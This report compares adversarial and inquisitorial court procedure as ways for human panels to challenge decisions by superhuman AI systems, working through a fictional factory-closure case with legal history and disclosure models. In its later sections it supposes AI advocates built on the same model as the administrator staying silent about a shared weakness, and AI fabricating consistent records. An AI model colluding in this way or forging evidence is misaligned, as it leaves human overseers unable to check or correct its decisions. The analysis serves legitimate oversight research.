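# Adversarial and inquisitorial procedure as models for challenging superhuman AI decisions

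## The two procedures and the decisions to be challenged

Courts have two main ways of establishing disputed facts. In an adversarial procedure, opposed parties gather and present the evidence, and a largely passive arbiter decides between them. In an inquisitorial procedure, the judge, or an official answering to the judge, leads the gathering and questioning of evidence. English and American courts are the usual examples of the adversarial model, and French and German courts of the inquisitorial one. Supporters of the adversarial model trust partisans to expose each other's errors, while supporters of the inquisitorial model trust a neutral inquirer.

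Both procedures developed to settle disputes between people, whose abilities differ, but not enormously. When an AI system makes decisions about people, the difference may be much larger. The person who rules on a challenge may be unable to follow the reasoning behind the decision, and the AI systems that argue the case may exceed that person's abilities by just as much. Neither procedure is obviously better suited to those conditions.

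In this report, the decision-maker is the AI system whose decision someone contests, and the challenger is the person or body contesting it. The arbiter, normally a human, rules on the challenge. An advocate's job is to win for one side, while an investigator gathers evidence for the arbiter and represents neither side. Advocates and investigators can be humans or AIs.

### Four questions

Saying who gathers the evidence, who questions the witnesses, who chooses the experts and who ends the inquiry describes a procedure better than calling it adversarial or inquisitorial. Germany is a useful example because the answers there depend on the kind of case.

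American and German civil courts both rely on the parties to supply the evidence, though this is less obvious in Germany. Kötz (2003), in *Civil Justice Systems in Europe and the United States*, explains that a German civil judge must accept any fact that one party alleges and the other does not dispute. The judge may not introduce independent evidence, even when the judge suspects that both sides are wrong. German lawyers call the result "formal truth". Kötz concludes that German civil procedure is an adversary system, whatever common lawyers call it. In a German criminal case, by contrast, the judge may question a confession and call further evidence in search of "material truth".

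German administrative courts, which hear complaints against public authorities, investigate cases themselves. The German reply to a questionnaire from ACA-Europe, an association of supreme administrative courts, calls this an inquisitorial system and contrasts it with the civil courts. Administrative courts are the most relevant here because a public authority's decision is the closest existing equivalent to a decision by an AI administrator. Andreas Decker, a judge of Germany's Federal Administrative Court, described their duty in his answers to *The role of science in environmental adjudication* (2019), a questionnaire from the European Union Forum of Judges for the Environment (EUFJE). The court must use every reasonable means to settle the essential question, and the parties' admissions do not bind it. But it need not look for flaws that nobody has raised and nothing in the file suggests.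 Even a court that investigates therefore depends partly on someone being able to spot a possible error. According to the UK answers to the EUFJE questionnaire, British judges may not investigate the science of an environmental case on their own initiative.

In a common-law trial, each side's lawyers examine their own witnesses and cross-examine the other side's. In a German civil court, as Kötz describes it, the judge invites the witness to tell the story without interruption, then asks questions to test and fill out the account, and occasionally dictates a summary for the record. The lawyers go last and usually ask little, partly because a long examination would imply that the judge had done the job badly. Section 397 of the German civil procedure code, reproduced in Wolf's *Legal Evidence in Germany*, entitles the parties to have useful questions put to a witness and lets their counsel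 ask directly.

American parties hire their own experts. Timmerbeil (2003), in *The Role of Expert Witnesses in German and U.S. Civil Litigation*, imagines a patient who sues a hospital over pain after an operation. The operation caused the pain according to one scientific method, but not according to another. Each side will hire an expert who uses the method that favours it. American federal judges may appoint their own expert, but in a survey that Timmerbeil cites, 81% had never done so. In Germany the court selects the expert after consulting the parties. British practice is between the two. A civil court can require both sides to agree on a joint expert, or have their separate experts meet and list the points on which they agree and disagree.

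Ending the inquiry can mean closing the evidence or closing the case. In an adversarial trial the parties largely control both, deciding when they have called enough witnesses and whether to settle. A German civil judge has more control over the evidence. Kötz gives the example of a seller who sues for the price of goods. The buyer replies that there was no contract, that the goods were defective and that the claim came too late. The judge may hear evidence only on the defence most likely to dispose of the case, and turn to the others only if necessary. But even in the administrative courts, where the judge must establish the facts, the claimant may end the proceedings at any time, as the Federal Administrative Court's *Principles of the administrative procedure* confirms. The inquiry therefore ends if the challenger gives up or the authority buys them off.

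### Origins and mixtures

Legal History Blog's *Langer on Fortescue on Adversarial and Inquisitorial Systems* (2015) relays the standard account, from an abstract by the legal scholar Máximo Langer, that the inquisitorial system began in continental Europe around the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. The Catholic Church and some secular jurisdictions were then building professional bureaucracies. Until then, a criminal case generally needed an accuser. From 1198 Pope Innocent III allowed church judges to summon witnesses and try a suspect without an accuser, and the Fourth Lateran Council endorsed the practice in 1215. Historians call the method Roman-canon procedure because it drew on Roman law and church (canon) law.

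The adversarial criminal trial, at least in its lawyer-dominated form, is much younger. For centuries English courts refused defence counsel to people accused of felonies, the serious crimes, and the judge ran a brief confrontation between victim and accused. Langbein (1999), in *The Prosecutorial Origins of Defence Counsel in the Eighteenth Century*, writes that English judges began to let defence counsel examine and cross-examine witnesses in the 1730s. Larson (2023), in *The Origins of Adversary Criminal Trial in America*, argues that American jurisdictions did so earlier, in the first decades of the century. Shoemaker, in *Representing the Adversary Criminal Trial*, reports that historians agree that barristers marginalised judges, juries and defendants at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court.

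Continental writers started using the two labels to compare whole countries' legal systems only in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, according to the American Society of Comparative Law's *On the Origins of the Accusatorial/Inquisitorial Divide in Comparative Law*. Before then, the labels referred to two kinds of process within one legal system. The older usage is more useful here, because someone designing an appeal against an AI decision doesn't have to adopt a country's entire legal system.

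Real legal systems mix the two procedures. In *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) use the legal models to study how online communities handle reports of harassment. They treat the models as ends of a spectrum, with no legal system at either extreme. Italy, long on the inquisitorial side, abolished its examining magistrates in 1989 and introduced cross-examination. Practice varies even within environmental law. In *Answers to Questionnaire on "The Role of Science in Environmental Adjudication"*, Sulyok and Bögös (2019) found that judges had full power to investigate the science on their own initiative in two-thirds of the jurisdictions surveyed, while the rest allowed it in particular cases or not at all. Cavallini and Cirillo (2024) reject the claim that either system of civil procedure is superior and argue that the two are not mutually exclusive. A designer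 can answer each of the four questions separately. German civil courts already do something similar, leaving the facts to the parties while the judge chooses the expert.

### The factory case

Both procedures can be applied to a fictional case in which a regional government has handed its water-protection powers to an AI system. The system forecasts that solvent from a factory will contaminate the wells that supply a nearby town, so it orders the factory to close. The owner appeals to a panel of three people, none of them a hydrologist. The outcome of the appeal depends on three different things.

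- **Sensor readings.** Instruments in the ground near the factory show solvent, at rising concentrations. The owner says that the instruments are faulty. The panel can order a fresh sample and send it to a laboratory of its own choosing, so this is checkable evidence: the arbiter can verify it without trusting whoever presents it.
- **The forecast.** The administrator puts the chance of serious contamination within ten years at 8%. It gets there by combining geology, rainfall, pumping rates and thousands of other inputs in a way that no human can retrace. Waiting ten years would hardly test the figure, since a single outcome is weak evidence about an 8% forecast.
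- **The accepted risk.** Suppose that everybody agrees on the 8%. Someone still has to decide whether such a risk to a town's water justifies closing a factory that employs 300 people. That is a value judgement, and skill at forecasting does not settle it.

European judges have considered a similar problem in the EUFJE questionnaire's case study, which concerns a groundwater production plant near a protected nature site. The developer's groundwater model was least certain at the edges of the area, where some especially sensitive wetland lay. The authority granted a permit with conditions, and an environmental group argued that it should have refused. The UK answers to EUFJE divide the dispute into much the same questions as above: whether the input data are authentic, how accurate the model is and how wide its margins of error are, and what legal test decides whether the project may go ahead.

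The legal test makes the permit case easier to judge. Sobotta (2019), a legal secretary at the EU's Court of Justice writing in a personal capacity, notes in *The role of science in environmental adjudication* that under the EU's Habitats Directive an authority may approve a project only once no reasonable scientific doubt remains about harm to the site. On that test the permit looks unlawful. The judges need to decide only whether a plausible doubt about the model remains, not whether the model is right. The rule sets in advance how much risk to accept, which replaces a question about hydrology with one that a non-specialist has some chance of answering. The factory panel has no such rule, and in its case the authority uses an uncertain forecast to stop an activity rather than to permit one.

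### Gaps in ability, and gaps in access

"Superhuman" here means that an AI system does the task in dispute reliably better than the best human experts a court could call to check it. AI does so in some fields but not in others. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI reported that its diagnostic system was right in 83% of very hard simulated cases, against 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. In general forecasting, which is closer to the factory case, Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports a statistical tie between the ten best bots and ten professional forecasters. Epoch AI, a research group, tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work and found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that none met its staff standard on any task.

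An ability gap is a difference in reasoning, knowledge or persuasive skill between two participants in the procedure, and its effect depends heavily on which two they are.

Of these gaps, courts are most familiar with the one between decision-maker and arbiter. Sobotta says that EU judges cannot develop technical competence to match the authorities they review. EU courts mostly respond by correcting only "manifest" errors, and Sobotta doubts that an error would count as manifest if finding it took specialist expertise. In the factory case, that standard would protect almost any mistake in the forecast. Judges elsewhere report similar trouble. Sulyok and Bögös collected difficulties that include judges being unable to decide between competing expert interpretations, and one comment describes judges assessing the science as "reasonably intelligent laymen".

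German courts defer less, at least in principle. According to Decker's answer to EUFJE, they review an authority's scientific assessment in full, with an appointed expert if necessary, until they reach a point where science offers no accepted standard for telling right from wrong. There the court may rely on the authority's view if it finds that view plausible. That rule applies where nobody knows the answer, but the factory panel may well face a forecast whose right answer the administrator can work out and no human can. The usual remedy is to hire an expert as good as the authority's. In that case no such person exists, so the panel has to turn to another AI.

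That creates a gap in ability between advocate and arbiter. If the owner hires an AI to argue the appeal, the panel must judge arguments from a system that can reason better than it can and may also be more persuasive. An inquisitorial panel that appoints an AI investigator faces the same difficulty, because it must decide whether to believe the investigator. The two systems differ in motive, since the advocate argues for the owner and the investigator works for the panel.

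A gap in ability between the two advocates is a different problem from a gap between the advocates and the panel. It affects equality of arms, the fair-trial principle that no party should face a substantial disadvantage in presenting its case. Two AI advocates can be equally capable while both far exceed the panel, or the government may use a strong system against an owner who can afford only a weak one. A procedure that relies on each side to catch the other's errors might work in the first situation and fail in the second.

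Exclusive access to records is a separate problem. The administrator may hold the raw sensor logs, the instruments' maintenance history and earlier runs of the forecast that gave different results. An owner without those records is at a serious disadvantage even with the best advocate. Access can also favour the owner, who knows what the factory stores in its tanks.

Courts can compel disclosure. Section 99 of Germany's code of administrative court procedure obliges authorities to hand over files and electronic documents, with exceptions for secrecy, and American litigants can demand documents from each other before trial. But disclosure does not ensure that anyone understands the material. A presentation for EUFJE says that a claimant who cannot see the basis of an official decision may be unable to present a justified claim, and that a power to review facts has little purpose if courts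 lack the tools to understand them. In the factory case, full disclosure could be enough to expose a broken sensor. It could also give three people every input and intermediate step of the forecast without enabling them to tell whether 8% is right.

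## The argument that contest between partisans finds the truth

Defenders of adversarial procedure don't need advocates to care about the truth. They argue that two people who each want to win will bring out more of it between them than one person who wants to know. The argument has five premises:

1. The parties' interests are opposed, so that whatever hurts one helps the other.
2. Each party can find and present the evidence that helps it.
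3. A party can withhold evidence but cannot forge it.
4. The arbiter can tell a claim that the other side has refuted from one that it has not.
5. A true case is easier to defend than a false one.

If all five hold, then whenever the arbiter is about to make a mistake, one party has a reason and the means to correct it, and the arbiter will recognise the correction.

The best-known reason for preferring two partisans to one neutral inquirer comes from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller and the lawyer John Randall, in a 1958 report for a joint conference of American practising lawyers and law schools. Somebody who investigates alone needs a working theory to know what to look for, and so labels the case early as a familiar kind. Evidence that fits the label then makes a strong impression, evidence against it gets less attention, and the provisional diagnosis becomes the conclusion. Fuller and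 Randall thought that only opposed presentation could counter this, because two advocates keep two interpretations under consideration until the arbiter has heard everything. A factory panel that ran its own inquiry might take the first rising sensor reading for an ordinary leak and start looking for the tank, while the owner's advocate has a reason to keep asking whether the sensor works.

John Henry Wigmore, who wrote the standard American treatise on evidence, called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth", though he granted that it perhaps filled the place that torture had held in medieval continental procedure. The cross-examiner asks about whatever the witness left out, such as the distance, the light or who paid for the report. The main reason to think a true case is easier to defend is that a truthful witness can answer these questions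 from memory, and the answers should fit each other and the other evidence. A liar has to invent answers on the spot, and any of them may contradict something the other side can prove.

### Why a naive panel can still be right

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. Suppose, for example, that the factory panel wants to know how badly solvent has contaminated the ground, on a scale from 0 to 10. The owner wants the lowest possible estimate, and the authority, which is defending its AI administrator's order, wants the highest. Anyone who holds the laboratory result can disclose or withhold it, but nobody can produce a false one.

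The first case is a panel that hears only from the owner but understands the owner's motives and knows that the owner has the result. If the panel responds to silence by guessing 5, the middle of the scale, an owner with any reading below 5 does better by disclosing it. The panel can work this out, so it takes silence to mean a reading between 5 and 10 and raises its guess to 7.5. Owners with readings of 5, 6 or 7 then also prefer to disclose, which raises the guess to 9, and so on until silence can only mean 10. A suspicious panel therefore learns the truth from a single partisan, without a contest.

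A naive panel keeps its estimate at 5 until somebody proves otherwise and infers nothing from silence, so an owner with a reading of 9 gains 4 points by saying nothing. If the authority also has the result, it will disclose a true reading of 9, raising the estimate to 9, while the owner will disclose a true reading of 2.

The panel's starting guess does not affect whether the truth comes out. Let *x* be the true reading and *e* the panel's estimate. If *e* is below *x*, the authority gains *x* − *e* by disclosing, and if *e* is above *x*, the owner gains *e* − *x*. If they are equal, neither side has anything to gain. More generally, according to Gentzkow and Kamenica, everything comes out if, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known.

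This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants laypeople to review expert decisions. The panel only has to read a laboratory result and believe it. It does not need to understand hydrology or have a theory about who is hiding what.

However, Milgrom and Roberts found that competition does not generally make up for an unsophisticated arbiter unless the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed or the arbiter is trying to advance the parties' own welfare. If a rival manufacturer joined the case on the authority's side, the panel would hear from another party, but one that also wanted a high estimate and so had no reason to reveal a reading of 2.

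The adversarial model does not require anyone to want the whole truth told, only that each fact has one party who wants it known. The owner can supply the facts that help the factory, and the authority can supply the rest. The model can therefore withstand an objection that looks fatal. In *The Search for Truth*, Frankel (1975), a federal trial judge in New York, observed that in civil cases it is rare for either side to want the whole truth told.

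The objection does hold for facts that embarrass both sides. A maintenance record might show that the owner's tanks leaked for years and that the authority ignored three warnings about them. Neither party gains by producing it, although the town that drinks the water would want to see it. This problem cannot arise when the dispute is about a position on a single scale from 0 to 10, because anything that moves the estimate helps one side. But real disputes have more than one scale, and the people with the most at stake may not be parties.

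### Forged evidence, and evidence that only one side holds

The same example shows what happens without honest evidence or equal access. The table gives a naive panel's final estimate, assuming it starts at 5 and averages contradictory results.

| True reading | Both sides hold it | Only the authority holds it | Both sides can forge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 (owner discloses) | 5 (authority stays silent) | 5 |
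| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 9 (authority discloses) | 9 (authority discloses) | 5 |

If both sides can forge evidence, the owner always produces a 0 and the authority a 10. The panel ends up at 5 whatever the truth is, so it learns nothing from hearing them.

If only the authority holds the reading, the panel learns it only when the reading favours the authority, and otherwise keeps its estimate at 5. If every reading from 0 to 10 is equally likely, the estimate is on average about 1.4 points too high, and it is never too low. Even an eloquent advocate for the owner cannot correct this error, because the owner has no reading to disclose.

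A more suspicious panel would do better, but only if it could be sure that the authority had a reading to hide. Suppose there is an even chance that the instrument failed and the authority knows nothing. Silence could then mean either a failed instrument or a hidden reading. A panel that reasons correctly will respond to silence with an estimate of about 4, and the authority will keep quiet about any reading from 0 to 4. If an owner's ground tests at 1, the panel's estimate will still be about 3 points too high.

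Most real evidence is harder to fake than a bare claim but easier to fake than a sealed laboratory result. Lipman and Seppi, in *Partial Provability in Communication Games*, show that even a very limited ability to prove claims can be enough for information to come out. Sanchirico, in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, goes further and argues that evidence nobody can falsify is unlikely to be the best choice even where it exists. Sanchirico's model relies on evidence whose cost depends on how the party actually behaved. An honest factory can assemble ten years of consistent waste records cheaply, while a dishonest one has to fabricate them. But the model aims to deter bad behaviour, and Sanchirico says that finding the truth plays no direct part in it. The approach also becomes less effective if an AI can fabricate ten consistent years of records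 at almost no cost.

Lawyers can shape evidence without forging it. In *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, Damaska writes that a party in a common-law trial often has to prepare its witnesses, so a lawyer may hear the testimony before the court does. In continental Europe, coaching a witness comes close to a crime. Distortion can also be unintentional. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review article, suggests that playing a partisan role skews how legal actors interpret evidence and what they believe about the case. Spamann (2020) gives the main finding in the title, *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*. An advocate who sincerely believes a slanted account is not lying, so an opponent has no lie to expose.

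### How hard partisans search

In the model, the parties already have the evidence. In practice someone has to find it, and supporters of the adversarial system say that partisans will look harder. The legal ethicist Monroe Freedman claimed in 1970 that partisan investigation maximises the chance that "all relevant facts will be ferreted out".

Lind, Thibaut and Walker tested that claim in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (1973), using 104 first-year law students who played lawyers in a stabbing case. In a tavern, Zemp had knocked Adams to the floor and thrown something at him, and Adams had stabbed Zemp with a piece of glass. The only issue was whether Adams had gone beyond self-defence.

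The students had five chances to buy facts about the case, at a price that rose with each fact, and then chose which ones to pass on to the judge. Half were told to win for a client and believed their pay depended partly on the verdict. The rest were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. Lind and colleagues also varied what each student believed about the opponent's instructions, and the share of facts on sale that favoured the student's side (25%, 50% or 75%).

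With balanced or favourable facts, the partisans searched no harder than the neutral students, but they searched harder when only 25% of the facts were on their side. In that case, they bought an average of 24.5 facts when they thought the opponent was neutral and 27.5 when they thought the opponent was another partisan, compared with 19.0 and 21.5 for the neutral students. Lind and colleagues' explanation is that a neutral lawyer stops searching once they feel confident about the case, while a partisan who is losing has to keep searching.

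Freedman's general claim therefore failed, but a narrower and arguably more valuable one survived. The side that the early evidence counted against made extra effort, and this is the side in which Fuller and Randall expected a lone investigator to lose interest.

Diamond and Zeisel, who reviewed this research in 1977, doubted that the finding would apply to working lawyers. Each student had only one case, whereas an overburdened public defender has many and may respond to a weak one by seeking a plea bargain and spending the time on a client with better prospects. That criticism may matter less for AI advocates, which can work on many cases at once. It would still apply if the owner had to pay for every hour of computing and decided that the appeal was hopeless.

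The law professor Keith Findley disputes the same premise because the two sides have unequal resources. *Adversarial Inquisitions* (2011), which draws on wrongful convictions, argues that the state controls the police investigation and usually the forensic laboratory too, while many defendants cannot afford any investigation of their own. A defendant may be desperate to find the missing evidence but have no way to look for it. Findley would keep partisan testing of the evidence but make the investigation more of a joint effort.

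Supporters of the adversarial model can reply that the solution is to pay for a better defence. That is a good answer where money is the obstacle, but it does not help an owner who can pay and still lacks the authority's records.

### What partisans keep back

Searching harder does not necessarily give the judge more facts. Lind and colleagues measured how far each student slanted the evidence, on an index where 0 meant passing on the same mix of facts the student had found and 1 meant the greatest possible slant. The neutral students averaged between 0.01 and 0.15, depending on the condition. The partisans averaged between 0.81 and 0.97, so they passed on almost nothing that hurt their client. When the researchers matched students into opposing pairs, the judge would have received between 18 and 20 different facts on average, with no reliable difference between partisan, neutral and mixed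 pairs.

Partisanship did affect the mix of facts the judge heard. Two neutral lawyers passed on roughly the mix they had found. Two partisans did the same when the facts were evenly balanced, but when the facts split 25–75, they gave the judge a split of about 36–64 because the weaker side had searched harder. When a partisan faced a neutral lawyer, the partisan's share of the facts rose every time, from 50% to 60% and from 75% to 88%. A procedure that gave the factory owner a zealous advocate and the authority a neutral one would probably favor the owner in the same way.

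Lind and colleagues thought it useful that partisan pairs helped the weaker side. The facts that lawyers happen to find first may be unrepresentative, and the extra search partly corrects for that. But when the first impression was right, the extra search makes the case look closer to the judge than it is. On a rough estimate from their figures, if lawyers find a 25–75 split, the partisans' version is nearer the truth only when more than about 30% of all the evidence favours the weaker side. The experiment stopped before any verdict, so it cannot show which version would lead judges to better decisions.

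Frankel objected mainly to this kind of selection. Courts wait for what the parties choose to present, and almost never know what the parties have chosen to leave out. Frankel argued that in a considerable share of cases, one of the lawyers cannot both win and tell the truth. Historians and doctors also search for facts, but they don't use the courtroom's adversarial method.

A defender could answer that the opponent will supply whatever a lawyer leaves out, which is how the laboratory result reached the naive panel. But in that case both sides held the same result, and disclosing it cost nothing. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) instead models a situation in which each party may hold a different piece of evidence, or none, and disclosure is expensive. For example, a company may have to pay lawyers to sort and redact documents, or reveal a trade secret to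 its competitors.

Suppose the owner has a mildly favourable soil test that costs money to disclose. If the owner is the only party, the panel will read silence as a bad sign, so disclosure may be worth the cost. If the authority is also likely to produce a test, the owner expects that second test to move the panel, on average, towards what the owner already believes. Silence is then less damaging, so the owner is more likely to save the money. The authority reasons in the same way. The panel gains a second source but learns less from each, and Kartik and colleagues show that it can end up worse off than with one party, even when the two parties want opposite things. They present this as qualifying earlier economic arguments for adversarial procedure, such as Shin's.

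The effect reverses if hiding evidence is more burdensome than disclosing it, for instance because the court punishes concealment. Each party then expects the other's evidence to reveal that it has withheld something, so each discloses more, and the panel always benefits from hearing a second party. That result gives some support to Frankel's own remedy, a professional duty of disclosure. He drafted a rule requiring lawyers to tell the court and the opponent about relevant evidence they did not intend to use, to correct misleading omissions, and to question witnesses with the aim of bringing out the whole truth.

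Frankel admitted that the proposal might be "visionary or outrageous, or both". A lawyer who must disclose unfavourable facts has less reason to look for them, and a client may not want to pay for someone with divided loyalties. The draft tried to address the first problem by holding lawyers responsible for whatever they would have learned with reasonable diligence. Freedman defended the existing system on different grounds, writing in 1998 that an essential function of adversarial procedure is to maintain a free society in which individual rights are central. That may well be a good reason to give the factory owner an advocate, but it doesn't show that the advocate makes the panel's decision more accurate.

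### Keeping the arbiter's mind open

The same three researchers had already tested Fuller and Randall's claim about premature judgement, in *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking* (1972). As Diamond and Zeisel describe the experiment, Thibaut, Walker and Lind first prejudiced half of their participants by reading them a series of cases in which the kind of conduct at issue had mostly turned out to be unlawful. All the participants then received 50 short factual statements about a new case, 25 suggesting that the defendant had acted lawfully and 25 suggesting the opposite. Half the participants got all 50 from a single presenter. The others got the favourable facts from a defence presenter and the unfavourable ones from a prosecution presenter. The researchers also varied which set came first.

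The prejudice generally produced more guilty verdicts, and whichever side went last had more influence. But the prejudice had a greater effect on participants who heard a single presenter than on those who heard two opponents give the same statements. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that people discount what they hear when they expect partisanship, and are less critical when a presenter seems balanced.

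This supports Fuller and Randall, but on a narrower point than the one they made. Each side had 25 facts, so there was no right answer and the experiment measured prejudice, not accuracy. The single presenter was also a poor imitation of an inquisitorial judge, who questions the witnesses and, as Damaska notes, works from a file. The participants only listened in both versions. Thibaut, Walker and Lind compared one presenter with two, which didn't test Fuller and Randall's worry that somebody who forms a theory during an investigation will then stop looking.

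Diamond and Zeisel had a broader objection to the research programme. They thought some of its inquisitorial procedures were "only parodies of the real world", since lawyers in European courts also oppose each other, suggest evidence and ask questions. An adversarial procedure can therefore do better than these experimental versions without doing better than a real inquisitorial court, such as a German administrative court.

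If the explanation about discounting is right, an arbiter who distrusts partisans will discount the truthful one as well as the untruthful one.

### Telling a refuted claim from an unrefuted one

Jerome Frank, a federal appeals judge whom Lind and colleagues call the adversary system's leading critic, thought that trial lawyers routinely make true testimony look false. In *Courts on Trial* (1949), he contrasted a "truth" theory of the trial with a "fight" theory, under which lawyers coach their witnesses, spring surprises and use cross-examination to make honest but nervous people seem like liars. He compared the result to throwing pepper in a surgeon's eyes during an operation.

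Cross-examination does expose liars, but Frankel called its techniques "equally lethal for heroes and villains". If that were literally true, cross-examination would give truthful witnesses no advantage over liars. For example, if it made 80% of each group look unreliable, an arbiter who saw a witness look unreliable would learn nothing about whether that witness was lying.

Wigmore's claim can still hold when lawyers abuse cross-examination, however, because it requires only that cross-examination discredit liars more often than truthful witnesses. If it discredits 80% of liars and 30% of truthful witnesses, an arbiter who began with no view either way should put the chance that a discredited witness is lying at about 73%. The lawyer who called the witness can also question them again and let a nervous person explain an apparent contradiction. Frank's examples are mostly of truthful witnesses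 who got no such help. It is hard to establish how often that happens in real trials because, as Damaska points out, researchers seldom have an independent record of what happened to compare with the verdict.

An explanation can repair challenged testimony only if the arbiter understands it. A juror can follow a witness who explains that she gave the wrong date because she was thinking of the previous Tuesday. But if the dispute is about how solvent flows through fractured rock, the panel may be unable to tell an explanation from an evasion.

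Frankel, after nine years as a trial judge, advised against having the arbiter ask more questions. An American judge comes to the trial without a file, and so may pursue an idea that the lawyers have already investigated and dropped, or expose one side's secret without suspecting the other's. Frankel started out disliking the image of the judge as umpire but gradually interrupted less. He acknowledged that Charles Wyzanski, another experienced judge, moved in the opposite direction over the same period. Frankel's reason is the judge's ignorance of the case, which a file could remedy, but a file will not help a panel that cannot follow the subject.

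### Two advocates far abler than the panel

If the owner and the authority each have an AI advocate, and the two advocates are equally capable and far more capable than the panel, some of the five premises hold up much better than others.

Advocates can still have opposed interests, because those interests depend on each advocate's goal and have little to do with its ability. The main danger is a shared interest that the panel doesn't know about. For example, if both advocates run on the same underlying model as the administrator, they might not mention a weakness that all three share.

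AI advocates would be better than human ones at finding helpful evidence, provided that both sides have the administrator's records and similar computing power. An AI advocate could rerun the forecast under thousands of different assumptions, where a human hydrologist might try ten. Lower disclosure costs should usually help too, though Kartik and colleagues found cases with several parties in which they left the arbiter worse off.

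**The bar on forgery** holds for the sensor readings, which the panel can check, but an advocate doesn't need to forge a forecast. If defensible models put the chance of serious contamination anywhere between 2% and 20%, the owner's advocate can honestly present the 2% and the authority's advocate the 20%. Even if the contest brings out every model in between, the panel will still not know how much weight each deserves. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, disclosure ends the argument because the arbiter can see that the disclosed result is true, whereas the panel cannot see whether an 8% forecast is correct.

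The argument assumes that **the arbiter can recognise a refutation**, which is not true for much of the forecast. The owner's advocate might show that the model mishandles fractured rock, and the authority's advocate might reply that a later correction cancels the error. The three panel members are not hydrologists, so they cannot judge whether that reply works, and another round of argument would give them more claims they cannot judge. The assumption holds where an advocate can reduce the dispute to something the panel can check, such as whether rainfall figures came from the wrong district. A superhuman advocate may be much better than a human at finding such a mistake, and the panel could confirm it in an afternoon.

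**The advantage of the true case** is the hardest part of the argument to judge. True statements are consistent with one another, while a false account needs repeated revision to avoid contradictions, and that should remain so however clever the advocates become. But a very able advocate may keep a false account consistent enough that the panel could not spot a contradiction. The opposing advocate might see the flaw at once and still be unable to get the panel to understand it.

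None of the premises helps decide how much risk to accept, which is a value judgement. Damaska compares procedures only on their factual findings because, he argues, "true" and "false" change their meaning once the question is whether conduct meets a legal standard. Advocates can still tell the panel what drawbacks each option has and whom it would hurt.

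## The argument that a neutral inquirer finds the truth

The inquisitorial model takes the search for evidence away from the people who stand to gain by it. Its supporters blame partisanship for many faults of adversarial trials, in which lawyers coach witnesses, experts favour whoever pays them, and facts that embarrass both sides stay hidden. Kötz asks whether a company considering building a new plant would ever collect information by putting its informants through a common-law trial.

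To find the truth, an inquirer with no stake in the result must also be motivated to keep looking, even for evidence that undoes earlier work. The argument also assumes that the inquirer has access to the evidence and knows what to ask.

### A judge-led case, step by step

German criminal courts come close to the pure inquisitorial model. Gross (1987), in *The American Advantage*, explains that the police and prosecutor first compile a file, and that the prosecutor must consider the evidence on both sides before charging anyone. The defence can read the file and ask for inquiries into whatever the investigators missed. At trial the judge usually questions the accused first, since the answers tend to narrow the dispute.

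A judge's duty to ask questions can be demanding even in a civil court, where the parties supply the facts. In *The German Advantage Revisited*, Bohlander draws on his experience as a German judge to describe a witness who said he knew nothing about the case and had no idea why he was there. The judge recorded this, let the witness go and dismissed the claim. The appeal court reversed the judgment because the judge should have asked the witness again, more thoroughly, whether he really knew nothing.

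Judges often tidy up a witness's wording as they dictate the record. Bohlander calls this questionable but harmless as long as the meaning stays the same. The witness and the parties have a right to hear the statement and suggest corrections, though they usually waive it.

If the case needs an expert, the court can choose one from lists that chambers of commerce and similar bodies keep. The expert normally writes a report and seldom appears in person. An expert who turns out not to be neutral can lose the fee, and either side can object to the court's choice or ask for a second expert. Bohlander adds that a judge who reads many reports on building defects or medical negligence gets better at scrutinising them and learns which experts are good, experience that jurors don't get.

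If the factory panel worked this way, it would start from the authority's file, order a fresh groundwater sample and question both the owner and the AI administrator. It would appoint its own expert, follow up evidence that helped either side, and give written reasons. The file is the weak point, because the administrator would have written most of it. Gross thinks the main safeguard against wrongful conviction, in both Germany and America, is probably the quality of the original police investigation. If so, a panel that relies on the administrator's file is at a serious disadvantage, however fairly it proceeds.

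### Langbein's case for the German judge

The legal historian John Langbein made the best-known argument for judge-led procedure in *The German Advantage in Civil Procedure* (1985). He argued that German courts strike a better balance between the responsibilities of lawyers and judges, a thesis Bryan defends in *Justice and Advantage in Civil Procedure* (2003).

Langbein (1987), in *Comparative Civil Procedure and the Style of Complex Contracts*, argued that judge-led questioning, court-appointed experts and the absence of witness coaching leave little room for trickery and distortion. German judges also save work because they are free to take the most promising issue first. American lawyers have to prepare for every issue in advance, since they cannot go back for more evidence once the trial has begun.

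Langbein believed that German lawyers were forbidden to talk to witnesses before trial, other than their own clients. Kötz describes a looser rule that advised against contact except in special circumstances and disappeared in the 1990s. Lawyers still avoid such contact because judges distrust a witness who has spent hours with counsel.

American business contracts are much longer than European ones, and Langbein thought this was because companies feared American litigation and tried to settle every contingency in advance. In one share exchange, the American lawyers' drafts ran to about 10,000 words and nearly drove the European side away. A European lawyer then wrote a 1,400-word version, and the Americans found that it contained everything they needed. These contracts are better evidence about the cost and unpredictability of American litigation than about whether it finds the truth, but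 they do reflect what people with money at stake think of the courts.

English courts are adversarial too, yet English contracts are far shorter than American ones, which a simple version of the theory cannot easily explain. Langbein attributed the difference to England's choosing judges on merit, requiring reasoned judgments, abolishing juries in commercial cases and making the loser pay the winner's costs. He concluded that the trouble with American procedure was less the adversary principle than the way Americans had implemented it. This is a large concession, because if able judges can make a partisan procedure work, some of the German advantage may come from the quality of the judges and have little to do with who asks the questions. The factory panel lacks comparable ability when it faces a forecast it cannot follow.

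### The replies

In *Whose Advantage After All?*, Bernstein accepted much of Langbein's account but thought Langbein had exaggerated the judge's power. He wrote that the investigating civil judge is "a chimera". A German civil judge can call only witnesses a party has named, and may question them only about the facts for which the party named them. The judge can appoint an expert or inspect an object without a request, but most of the time the court and the parties share the work.

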